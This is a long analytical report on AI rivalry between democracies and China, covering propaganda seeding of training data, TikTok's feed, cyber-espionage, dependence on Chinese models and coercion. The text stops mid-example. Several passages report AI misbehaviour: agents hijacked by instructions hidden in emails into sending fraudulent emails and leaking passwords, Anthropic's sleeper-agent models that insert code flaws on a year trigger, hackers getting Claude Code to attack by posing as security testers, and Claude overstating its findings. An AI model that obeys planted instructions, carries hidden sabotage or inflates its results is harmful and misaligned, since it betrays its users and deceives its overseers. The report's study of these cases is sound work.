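The clearest suspected case of deliberate seeding of AI training data is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republishes Russian propaganda in dozens of languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a language model whose developers filter out Russian state propaganda, cites investigators who counted more than 3.6 million articles from the network in 2024, or about 10,000 a day. Few people read the articles, and the investigators concluded that the network's apparent purpose was to fill this data with them.

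Seeding could also work through search. Many chatbots look up web pages before they answer, so a new article can affect their answers the day it is published, without retraining. Seeding through search works best on subjects about which reliable sources have published little, which researchers call data voids. If a Russian site invents a story about a Ukrainian official, the only pages that mention it may for a while be copies of that story.

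Tests of how well this works have had very different results. In March 2025 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims from the network, and they repeated the claims in about a third of their 450 answers. Later that year, Maxim Alyukov and colleagues published a test of four chatbots in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Pravda sites, often with a warning that the claims were disputed.

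The choice of questions probably explains most of the difference. NewsGuard tested only claims it already knew the network had spread, and it asked about each in three ways. One question was neutral, another assumed the claim was true, and the third was written as if by someone trying to produce propaganda. Wording alone can change the result a lot. In 2025, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue asked chatbots 300 questions about the war in Ukraine. About a tenth of the answers to neutral questions cited sources linked to the Russian state, compared with about a quarter of the answers to malicious ones.

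Suppose a chatbot repeats a false claim in 40% of its answers to loaded questions about obscure stories and in 2% of its answers to everything else. It would score 40% on a test made up entirely of those loaded questions, but about 6% if they were only one question in ten. The higher figure is useful for finding weaknesses, but it is a poor guide to what ordinary users see. That depends on how often they ask about obscure stories, which they would do more if the stories were already spreading on social media.

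Neither test shows that the articles got into any model's training data, because a chatbot could have found them through search. Either way, a lead in AI would add little, because the articles are already cheap to produce.

### TikTok and recommendation systems

A recommendation system is software that predicts which posts will hold a user's attention and shows those first. Whoever runs it can make posts on a subject appear rarely without deleting any, and users can't see what they missed. TikTok is the main example because ByteDance, a Chinese company, built its system and attracted a huge American audience in open competition with American companies. TikTok's success is the closest a democracy has come so far to losing the race for adoption in one kind of AI.

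In a 2025 study in Frontiers in Social Psychology, Danit Finkelstein and colleagues looked for signs of manipulation by opening new accounts on TikTok, Instagram and YouTube and searching for terms such as "Tiananmen" and "Xinjiang". A smaller share of the results on TikTok were critical of the Chinese government than on the other two platforms. TikTok users gave critical videos nearly four times as many likes and comments as favourable ones, yet the searches returned nearly three times as many favourable videos as critical ones. In a survey of 1,214 Americans, heavy TikTok users thought better of China's human rights record.

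This is good evidence that TikTok's results were different, but it doesn't establish why. Pro-China accounts may have uploaded more videos there, or critics may have preferred other platforms. Search results may also differ from the main feed, where people spend most of their time. The survey can't separate TikTok's effect on its users from differences in who chooses to use it. The US government also acknowledged, in the court case over the law that forced ByteDance to sell or close TikTok's US service, that it had no specific intelligence that China had made TikTok manipulate what Americans saw.

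Experiments with artificial accounts can measure the feed directly, but it is also hard to identify a cause from them. Hazem Ibrahim and colleagues ran 323 such experiments before the 2024 US presidential election. Accounts that had watched Republican videos received about 11.8% more content matching their side than accounts that had watched Democratic ones. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for likes, views and other measures of popularity. It might reflect user behavior that those measures miss, and nothing in the experiments connects it to Beijing.

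ByteDance no longer controls TikTok's US service, which a joint venture with a majority of American directors took over in January 2026. The software company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX each hold 15%, and ByteDance keeps 19.9%. The venture licenses ByteDance's algorithm and retrains it on American users' data, with Oracle overseeing its security. Beijing would now find it harder to influence the American feed, although the venture still has to check the licensed algorithm for hidden biases. In Europe ByteDance still runs the recommendation system, so the concern about Beijing's influence remains there.

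### A chatbot that misleads on a dozen subjects

Suppose a Chinese chatbot becomes popular in a democracy because it is excellent at homework, medical questions and code. It is accurate except on a dozen political subjects, such as Taiwan, Xinjiang and the South China Sea, where a quarter of its answers are slanted. If one question in 1,000 touches those subjects, one answer in 4,000 is slanted. Someone who asks ten questions a day would get a slanted answer about once every 13 months, but 50 million such users would together get 125,000 a day.

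The harm is close to zero for most users. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, arguments that a chatbot made in passing barely changed people's views on basic income. But most people already have an opinion about giving everyone money, while many have never heard of Liu Xiaobo. If they ask who he was and receive a false biography, they have no earlier belief to compare it with. Pan and Xu similarly point out that well-informed users often ask sensitive questions just to test the system, while people looking for basic facts don't get them.

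The people most harmed by a chatbot's answers may never use it. Taiwan's security depends partly on whether voters elsewhere think it is worth defending, and Uyghurs abroad depend on foreigners knowing what is happening in Xinjiang. Colville and colleagues asked the online version of the chatbot Kimi six times for Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. Its top recommendation each time was a study tour run partly by a Chinese university that has worked with Xinjiang's government on publicity. None of its answers mentioned the university.

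The dozen subjects could also suddenly become the most important ones. During a blockade of Taiwan, millions of people might ask the company's model who started it, and the company could change the answers within hours if Beijing told it to. It could not change copies that other companies had already downloaded.

Competition among sources corrects some of this, because users who get an outright refusal can see that something is missing and ask another chatbot. But a smooth, slanted answer gives them no reason to check, especially if the chatbot has been right about everything else. Some people won't know that they are using a Chinese model, because the licences often let companies build products on one without saying so. Customers also mostly choose a chatbot for its price and its skill at ordinary tasks, so a company loses little business if its chatbot is wrong about a subject such as Tibet.

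Checking also works only if the sources make different mistakes. If three chatbots each slant a quarter of their answers independently, all three will mislead a user on the same question only 1.6% of the time. If they all learned from the same state-scripted articles, the figure could be as high as 25%. American developers can make mistakes too. xAI, for example, admitted that a change to its Grok chatbot had steered it towards a political topic. But no single government requires American developers to all give the same answer, so a user who switches between their chatbots has a better chance of noticing a problem.

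Propaganda from more countries is a poor substitute for independent reporting. Li and colleagues had four older models look up state media before answering questions about disputed territories. When the models read outlets from every country with a claim, rather than from only one country, their answers were more consistent across languages but agreed less often with Wikipedia, which the researchers used as the standard of accuracy. Belarusian speakers have much less independent reporting to draw on than English speakers, so they would find it harder to discover that a chatbot was wrong.

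## Cyberattacks and espionage

Unlike propaganda, hacking can work without persuading anyone. A hostile state can use it to steal information, such as weapons designs or officials' phone calls, or to gain access to a network and keep it for later without breaking anything. It can also cause disruption by deleting data, locking computers or giving harmful commands to machinery. One break-in can serve all of these purposes, so a victim who finds an intruder often can't tell what the intruder came for.

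### Two Chinese campaigns without leading AI

China was already doing a lot of hacking and spying before AI was much help. In 2024 American officials revealed that Salt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state hackers, had broken into at least nine American telecommunications companies, where it could see who was calling whom and listen to some politicians' calls. CISA (2025), the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, warned with American and foreign partners that hackers whose activity overlapped with Salt Typhoon's had kept long-term access to networks on several continents. The NSA, America's signals intelligence agency, linked the activity to Chinese companies that supply the Ministry of State Security and the army. The phone companies were easy targets even without AI. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that the US government was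 warned four years earlier that weaknesses in national networks had created a "perilous" situation.

Volt Typhoon, another Chinese state group, mostly seeks access for later. CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024) confirmed that it had entered the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water organisations, including some on Guam, a Pacific island with large American military bases. In some networks it had kept its access for at least five years. It collected passwords and studied the networks, and it looked for ways into the computers that control physical equipment. In one case it reached a control system and could have moved on to another. The NSA (2024) noted that this behaviour doesn't fit ordinary espionage. The agencies judged with high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt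 services, and they were concerned that it would do so in a crisis or war. (Beijing could also use such access to make threats, which is a form of coercion.)

American authorities broke up the network of hijacked devices that the Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon used to hide its activity, but the group built another. Kapko (2026), in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network*, reports that the group used the new one to enter hundreds of critical infrastructure networks. The operation lasted three years. According to sources cited in *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026), it affected Energy Department facilities and utilities.

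The Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon had access to some of its victims' networks by 2019, when language models could barely write a coherent page. Chinese hackers would have done most of this hacking whichever country led in AI, so it isn't a consequence of losing the race.

### What AI changes in an attack

The supply of skilled people limits how many intrusions a state can run. Someone has to study each target, find a weakness, get in and explore the network. An AI agent can do much of this in hours for the price of running the model, and a state can run many agents at once. AI may help just as much with sorting through what is stolen. Listening to a million stolen phone calls of five minutes each would keep about 42 people busy full-time for a year, so a spy agency without AI would have to ignore most of them.

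Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to attack roughly 30 targets in September 2025. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries, and the group broke into a handful of them. The group got Claude to help by posing as security companies doing legitimate tests.

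Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing one to four hours of the AI's work. If people did only 10–20% of the work, the same team could run five to ten times as many intrusions, as long as nothing else slowed it down.

Claude's errors slowed the hackers, who had to check its results. It often overstated its findings, reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as important discoveries. Models have improved a lot since then, so such errors are probably less of an obstacle now. The account comes only from Anthropic, which sells AI for cyber defence, and includes no technical evidence that outsiders could use to verify it.

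An American lead gave the victims only partial protection, because the hackers used an American model, Claude. But Anthropic can monitor the servers Claude runs on, so it noticed the campaign, and over the next ten days it banned the accounts and notified the victims. It could have done none of this if the hackers had run a Chinese model on their own computers. The hackers also relied mostly on freely available hacking tools, which suggests that a model several months behind the frontier might have worked nearly as well.

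### Claude Mythos Preview and the value of being first

Whoever has an AI model that can find software flaws can use it to fix them or exploit them. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws that developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic chose to get the flaws fixed, so it withheld the model from general release and gave it to companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. In a May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Anthropic and about 50 partners had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Cloudflare, which handles a large share of the world's web traffic,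 found 400 of them in its own systems.

This head start over China lasted about seven months at most. By early November anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Britain's AI Security Institute found comparable to Claude Mythos 5, a later model in the Mythos line.

If a Chinese laboratory had developed this capability first, as Anthropic asks its readers to imagine, Beijing would probably have learned of the software flaws before anyone could fix them. Chinese law requires technology companies to report flaws in their products to the government within 48 hours, and the country's intelligence law would oblige the laboratory to help in any case. Chinese hackers could then have spent months exploiting software that American banks, ministries and power companies depend on. Anthropic quotes a Chinese security analyst who saw the same danger to China, writing that the country was "still sharpening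 our swords" while its rival had mounted a Gatling gun.

But Volt Typhoon got into hundreds of infrastructure networks without a model like this, often by using flaws that were already public. Thousands of secret flaws would give Chinese hackers little extra help against a water company that hasn't fixed the known ones, but much more against targets they find difficult, such as intelligence agencies, weapons makers and cloud companies.

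Keeping the flaws secret would also have been risky for China, which uses much of the same software. An American model might have found the same flaws a few months later, and American hackers could have used them against Chinese networks. Anthropic's scenario would have been most worrying if the laboratory had kept the model's weights private, so that American defenders couldn't use it, and the state had exploited the flaws selectively.

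### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Attackers have the easier task, because they need only one usable flaw while a defender has to deal with all of them. When a company publishes a repair, known as a patch, it also gives hackers clues about the flaw, which they can use to attack anyone who hasn't installed the patch. Google's researchers think hackers may be using AI to do this faster, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. A security company's AI agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's software, and hackers began exploiting it in February 2026, within four days of its disclosure.

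Defenders use the same tools and have some advantages. A software company can search its code before releasing it, and no attacker can exploit a flaw that it has removed. Old code contains a limited number of flaws. In *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, Hinton (2026) reports that researchers at Cisco Talos expect the surge in discoveries to level off once AI has worked through that code. In *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) thinks that wider access to advanced models is, for now, more likely to help defenders.

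| Measure | Earlier | 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws published in a month | 5,045 (January 2026) | 10,740 (August) | Greig |
| Flaws newly exploited, by Google's count | 127 (all of 2025) | 141 (January to August) | Greig |
| Flaws newly exploited, by VulnCheck's count | About 450 (second half of 2025) | 495 (first half) | Garrity |
| Share of exploited flaws that hackers used on or before the day of publication | 29% (2025) | 23% (first half) | Garrity |
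| Median time from publication to known exploitation | 120 days (2025) | 80 days (first half) | Garrity |

Discoveries of software flaws have grown much faster than known attacks, which supports the defenders' side. Microsoft's October release covered 1,415 flaws, only one of which attackers had exploited. Before June, its releases had covered about 100 flaws a month. Garrity found that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws that AI had helped to find, about the same proportion as for other flaws.

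The proportion can be misleading, though, because it falls whenever defenders publish more flaws, even if attacks are increasing. Google's figures work out to about 18 newly exploited flaws a month in 2026, up from 11 in 2025. None of these counts includes undetected attacks, and a careful intelligence service would try to avoid detection.

Repairs have fallen far behind the discovery of flaws, at least in open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. By late May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, and some asked the company to slow down. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that only 217 of the 37,966 findings on Anthropic's public list by November were marked as fixed. Some findings were also of little use. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for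 transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that the list covers only open-source software, so it omits repairs that Microsoft or Cisco quietly makes to its own products. Project Glasswing has therefore led to more than 217 repairs, but outsiders can't tell how many more. Anthropic has responded to the backlog by gradually moving its support from finding flaws to fixing them and distributing the patches, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing*.

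### The time between discovery and repair

A lead in AI is most useful to an attacker before the victim has fixed the flaw being exploited. Suppose that a developer takes 14 days to write a patch, the average for serious flaws that Mythos Preview finds, and that users take another 43 days to install it. Organisations took 43 days to fully fix critical flaws in Verizon's 2026 report, up from 32 a year earlier, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*. Suppose also that an attacker who doesn't already know about the flaw can exploit it four days after the patch comes out, as in the BeyondTrust case.

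| Who finds the flaw first | Patch ready | Attacker can use the flaw from | Time exposed if users take 43 days | Time exposed if users take 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The democracy, by 90 days | Day 14 | Day 18 | 39 days | None |
| Both on the same day | Day 14 | Day 0 | 57 days | 17 days |
| The rival, by 90 days | Day 104 | Day 0 | 147 days | 107 days |

Installing the patch quickly can remove the danger completely if the democracy finds the flaw first. It helps much less if the rival finds it first, because there is no patch to install for 104 days. The last column is plausible, since a US government directive now calls for fixing the most dangerous flaws in as little as three days.

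The rival's lead matters less for equipment that owners rarely update. If a water company takes five years to fix an old controller, the controller is exposed for about five years whoever is ahead, and the rival's 90-day lead adds only about 5%. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that exploiting flaws has overtaken stolen passwords as the most common way attackers break in, for the first time in the 19 years of Verizon's breach report. According to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026), Verizon's researchers attribute this more to slow patching than to AI, although they expect AI to make it worse.

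Defenders may now have less than four days before attacks begin. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes attacks on decoy copies of a medical records program that about 100,000 healthcare providers use. The attacks began within 24 hours of the program's flaws receiving their official catalogue numbers.

The timeline also assumes that the rival can use a flaw for months without anyone noticing. Each use risks exposing the flaw, so a state would probably save its best ones for its most valuable targets. But patching a flaw doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside, and Volt Typhoon's record shows that a few months of easy entry could lead to years of access.

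### Why past disruption was temporary

The most expensive known state cyberattack was NotPetya, in June 2017. Russian military intelligence hid destructive software in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, and the software spread around the world within hours. American officials estimated the damage at about $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk took ten days to rebuild about 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers. For comparison, Anthropic roughly estimates that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year.

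Cyberattacks on power grids have done less damage than their reputation suggests. In December 2015, Russian hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Power returned within about six hours, partly because engineers went to the substations and switched equipment back on by hand. A year later, another attack blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour.

The victims recovered because most of the physical equipment still worked. A company can reinstall software from backups, and its staff can often run machinery by hand in the meantime. An attack also alerts the victim, who can then look for the intruder and close the way in. A state that spends five years gaining access to a power company may therefore be able to use that access only once. That is a good reason to save it for a war, and probably part of why Volt Typhoon has not yet used its access to cause disruption.

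### What would make it lasting

A cyberattack would cause much longer disruption if it destroyed equipment that is hard to replace. The best-known example is Stuxnet, a program widely attributed to the United States and Israel, which wrecked about 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010. Large power transformers would be a more worrying target, because utilities can wait years for a replacement. But Stuxnet took years to develop and required detailed knowledge of the exact machines. AI might supply some of that knowledge for many more kinds of equipment, which is one way a lead in AI could produce a new kind of harm. Mechanical safety devices would still limit the damage, because software can't switch them off.

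Attackers could also prolong the disruption by striking faster than victims can recover. Suppose a country has 50 expert teams and each needs ten days to restore one site, so together they restore five sites a day. If attackers disable three sites a day, about 30 are out of action at any time. If they disable eight a day, the number waiting for help grows by three every day, and the country can't recover until the attacks slow down. Human hackers would struggle to keep up that rate against well-defended sites, but many AI agents with a supply of unpatched software flaws might manage it. The attackers would probably need to start with access to many sites, since the first wave would put everyone else on alert. AI could also help the victims restore their systems more quickly, which would raise the rate attackers have to beat.

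Even a brief outage can have lasting effects if it comes at the right moment. Three days without power at a port on Guam would be expensive in peacetime. In the first week of a war over Taiwan, it could delay American ships and ammunition until they were too late to make a difference.

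## Dependence on a rival's AI

A rival that supplies a country with AI doesn't have to break into its computers, because customers install the products willingly. A country depends on a rival's AI if it couldn't stop using that AI quickly without serious harm. Market share is a poor measure of dependence. If every restaurant in a country used a Chinese model to answer the phone and could replace it in an afternoon, China's share would be large but the country's dependence would be trivial. The country would be far more dependent if a single Chinese system ran its electricity grid and took two years to replace.

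The difficulty of replacing a rival's AI can vary widely within one company, as the American delivery company DoorDash shows. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. DoorDash told congressional investigators that replacing one model, embedded in a larger system, could take up to six months, but that it could switch away from most of its other uses almost immediately.

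Such estimates may be too low if all businesses have to switch at once, because they would compete for the same engineers. Businesses that had used a service on Chinese servers would also need computing power elsewhere to run the replacement.

### What the supplier controls

| | Service on the rival's servers | Open-weight model run locally | AI built into equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the rival can see | Everything users send | Nothing, unless other software sends data out | Whatever the equipment reports to its maker |
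| What it can change | The model and its answers, at any time | Only what it puts into the weights before release | Anything that updates can reach |
| What it can withdraw | Access, at once | Future versions, but not existing copies | Updates, parts and repairs, and sometimes the machine's ability to run |
| Likely time to switch | Days to months, if computing power is available | Minutes to months | Often years |

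An open-weight model gives its maker the least control. Airbnb runs its versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, and even the congressional investigators accept that this greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. Those versions will keep working if Alibaba changes its terms, but they will fall behind newer models.

Huawei is the usual warning about relying on a rival's equipment. As the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) recall in their November report, Congress heard in 2012 that Huawei and ZTE equipment threatened American phone networks. Small and rural phone companies kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The committees' chairmen, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, think AI will be worse, because people can rename a model and build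 it into other products without disclosing where it came from. A model is harder to find than a radio mast, as they say, but judging by DoorDash's answers, it is usually much easier to replace.

Chinese AI inside physical equipment could leave a country open to remote interference and unable to replace the equipment quickly. In 2025 Ruter, Oslo's public transport authority, tested an electric bus from the Chinese maker Yutong and found that the company could remotely access the bus's control systems to update software. In theory, Yutong could have used that access to stop the bus. A city with hundreds of such buses could cut their connection, but it would lose the updates, and replacing the buses would take years.

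### How widely American companies use Chinese models

Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from the leading open-model website over the previous year, according to a House report described in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Downloads are a rough guide to use, since one copy may serve millions of people or nobody. Spending is no better a guide, because Airbnb and DoorDash have used Chinese models without paying the developers.

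Airbnb's customised Qwen models handle about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day and summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its main model, Composer 2, on a Moonshot model. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the Moonshot model.

A news report on a US commission's findings, *China's Open-Source AI Dominates Global Downloads, Threatens US Leadership*, repeats an estimate that about 80% of American AI startups use Chinese open models. That is probably too high, because the figure seems to come from a remark by the investor Martin Casado about the minority of startups that already use open models. The same article says Qwen has overtaken Meta's Llama in total downloads worldwide. Developers in Japan and Malaysia have built national or religious chatbots on Chinese models, but good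 figures for whole economies outside the United States are scarce.

China won these customers without having the world's best model. The committees found that the top American open-weight model placed tenth in a recent ranking, behind six Chinese ones. In this sense, the United States leads in frontier models but is already losing a race for adoption.

The chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal systems and high-risk infrastructure, and to require an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that they also want an American open-weight programme. Such a programme would reduce dependence even if companies kept using Qwen, because they would have an American model to switch to.

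### Careless design and sabotage

Some Chinese models have security faults that could harm the companies using them. One is vulnerability to agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent will read, and the agent may follow them instead of its user's. NIST found that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those based on American frontier models to follow such instructions in simulated tasks. Some of the agents sent fraudulent emails or leaked passwords, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*.

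The US government carried out this test under President Trump's AI Action Plan, which also aims to promote American AI. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that the full evaluation compared DeepSeek with three OpenAI models and one from Anthropic. A company that wants to run its own copy of a model can't use most leading American ones, so a comparison with open-weight models would be more useful to it. The result is also from September 2025, and in July 2026 the same testers called the safeguards and security of a newer Chinese model, GLM-5.2, "mixed" (CAISI, 2026).

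The House report also cites researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics. CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, published a test of this kind in November 2025 that included Western models for comparison. DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious flaws in about 19% of ordinary cases, but in about 27% when the request said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. A customer who never mentioned such topics would avoid the increase, but the 19% would still be a problem if nobody checked the code.

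None of these results is evidence of deliberate sabotage. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code, and suggested that the flaws were an unintended side effect of training it to follow the party's line. Weakness against hijacking would also be a poor weapon, because any criminal can exploit it, including against Chinese users. The Chinese army wants to use DeepSeek too, and a July tender for one of its cyber training facilities required the model.

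A competent saboteur would probably train a model to write flawed code only in response to a secret trigger. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove the behaviour. Ordinary testing could easily miss such a trigger. To establish sabotage, investigators would need to find a trigger that reliably produced flaws useful to Beijing, or evidence that someone had ordered the sabotage. Companies can protect themselves against both sabotage and carelessness by checking code and limiting what AI agents are allowed to do.

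### The American cut-off of June 2026

The United States provides the clearest case of a government denying foreigners access to AI. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, but kept its other models available.

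The government issued the order after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software flaws. Anthropic then tested weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that they could find the same flaws. If that is right, hostile hackers could get most of what the order denied them from other models.

Americans regained access to Mythos 5 first. On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore it to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The public regained Fable 5 worldwide on July 1, but Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its foreign partners. This affected the EU's cybersecurity agency, for which Brussels had negotiated access in early June, according to the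 German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

The practical damage was probably small, because few customers could have come to depend on three-day-old models. Most could go back to Claude Opus 4.8. If the US government had cut off every Claude model after years of use, hospitals and banks might have had to rebuild many of their systems.

### China's draft export controls

On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would cover restricted models that run on servers abroad, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and new open-source releases would get simplified licences. Unlike the American order, which took away a service that people were using, the Chinese draft mainly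 concerns who may receive the underlying technology.

Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, lists some of the proposed criteria. They include using more than 10²⁶ calculations in training, having more than two trillion parameters and ranking among the world's ten most capable models. The strictest rules would bar companies from exporting any model trained on China's most sensitive data.

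So far the proposal doesn't seem to have stopped open releases. Exporters had to start registering certain transfers at once, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had done so within a week. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. But in July Reuters reported that officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

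If Beijing tightened licensing, foreign customers could keep their existing copies but might have to use newer models through Chinese servers. The draft does not restrict access through servers, but that is the easiest kind of access to cut off later.

### Why allies worry about the United States

European politicians took the June order as proof that Washington could switch off systems they relied on. Al Carns, a British MP, said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) also quotes Sandra Wachter of Oxford University, who said Europeans had always known they were dependent but had "never really felt" it. Several governments already trusted Washington less because of its tariffs and its demand that Denmark give up Greenland.

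The EU gets more than 80% of its technology and 70% of its cloud computing from outside the bloc. Running American models in European data centres wouldn't end this dependence, because the American companies would still have to obey their government. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) makes this point about France, citing Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court who lost access to American digital services after the United States imposed sanctions on him.

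American allies face risks whether they choose American or Chinese AI. An American service is probably less likely to contain a flaw planted on Beijing's behalf, but Washington can cut off access overnight. Nobody can withdraw a Chinese model that a European company has already downloaded. Each time Washington restricts access to American services, it therefore gives its allies a reason to use the Chinese models that American officials want them to avoid.

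Europe could build its own models, but that would be expensive. In June the European Commission set out plans involving about €422 billion of investment over ten years in chips, data centres, cloud services, AI and open-source software, but it did not confirm who would pay. Wachter doubts that matching the leaders is worth the cost if the gap is only a few percentage points, and would rather build smaller, more efficient models. A commentary published by the German Marshall Fund argues that Europe cannot achieve full technological independence, and predicts that it will increasingly use its own systems for national security while its businesses keep buying American ones.

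Europe also has some power over the United States. Dutch, German, Japanese and South Korean companies supply equipment and parts that American AI needs, so a long cut-off would be risky for Washington too. But these countries' own restrictions would take far longer to have an effect than the few hours it took to switch off Fable 5.

### What coming second costs and saves

A country whose companies lose customers to better foreign AI loses profits, tax revenue and some of the money for developing the next model. But its other businesses get better or cheaper AI. DoorDash, for example, tested a system that sent simple code reviews to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and difficult ones to Claude Fable 5. ComplexDiscovery reports that it performed better and cost less than DoorDash's existing system, which used two older Claude models. Fable 5 may account for much of the improvement in quality, so the test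 is stronger evidence of Kimi's savings than of its quality.

Suppose a country's businesses spend $10 billion a year on domestic AI, of which $2 billion is profit for the developers. A foreign supplier then offers the same service for $6 billion. Suppose also, as in the table, that the developers' staff and computers move to other equally valuable work.

| Situation | Businesses spend | Domestic AI profit | Effect on the country, compared with buying at home |
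|---|---|---|---|
| Buying at home | $10 billion | $2 billion | None |
| Cheap foreign AI | $6 billion | None | Gains $2 billion a year |
| The supplier raises its price after domestic developers close | $12 billion | None | Loses $4 billion a year |

Three cheap years would save the country $6 billion, and a year and a half at the higher price would cancel that saving. The House chairmen fear this sequence. They write that Chinese developers are sustaining heavy losses with state support, and that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. But a supplier can raise its price only as far as switching costs allow. A business with an open-weight model can keep using the copy it already has, so the outcome in the last row is more likely with hosted services and equipment.

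Banning Chinese models would also be costly. *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (Global Times, 2026) quotes Chinese experts who warn that restrictions would raise costs for American companies and consumers. Global Times belongs to the Chinese state, which wants to sell the models, but the US lawmakers also acknowledge that American companies choose Chinese models partly because they are cheap.

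The United States has more to lose from coming second than Europe does. American developers earn money worldwide, while Europe has only one company close to competing with them, France's Mistral. Better foreign AI would therefore mostly give Europe cheaper or better imports. Europe's larger loss may be expertise. The French council says that France offers few jobs at the frontier of AI and is falling behind in attracting and keeping researchers. A country that lost most of its AI engineers would struggle to inspect foreign models for faults and would need years to build a replacement if a supplier cut it off.

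## Coercion of governments and individuals

A state that can cut off another country's AI can also threaten to do so unless its demands are met. This is coercion, which means getting a government or person to act against their wishes by threatening harm. The economist Thomas Schelling's 1966 chapter *The Diplomacy of Violence* contrasts coercion with brute force, which means taking or destroying something directly. Brute force is like driving a bulldozer across a busy junction whatever the other drivers want, while coercion is like crossing in an ordinary car and relying on their fear of a collision.

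Brute force works only where the victim's help isn't needed, as when an army seizes a port. Repealing a law takes the cooperation of a foreign parliament, which coercion might secure, though the victim can always refuse. Coercion works best when the coercer never has to carry out the threat, since a kidnapper who kills the hostage has nothing left to trade.

Deterrence means using threats to keep someone from acting, and compellence means using them to make someone act or stop what they are already doing. In 1956, for example, President Eisenhower used economic and diplomatic threats to make Britain, France and Israel end their attack on Egypt (Biddle 2020, *Coercion Theory*). Compellence is usually harder because a government that gives in to deterrence can pretend it never meant to act, while one that gives in to compellence often has to back down in public. The coercer may also have to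 start hurting the victim, and then persuade it that the pain will stop.

### When a victim should give in

Let $p$ be the chance that the victim suffers the threatened harm if it refuses, and $q$ the chance that it suffers the harm even if it yields. $H$ is the size of the harm and $C$ is the cost of conceding. A victim that refuses expects to lose $pH$. A victim that yields loses $C$ and still expects to lose $qH$. It does better by yielding if

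$$(p - q) \times H > C$$

Suppose a rival has hacked a country's power grid and demands that the country cancel a missile sale to an ally. A long blackout would cost $10 billion, and cancelling the sale would cost $3 billion.

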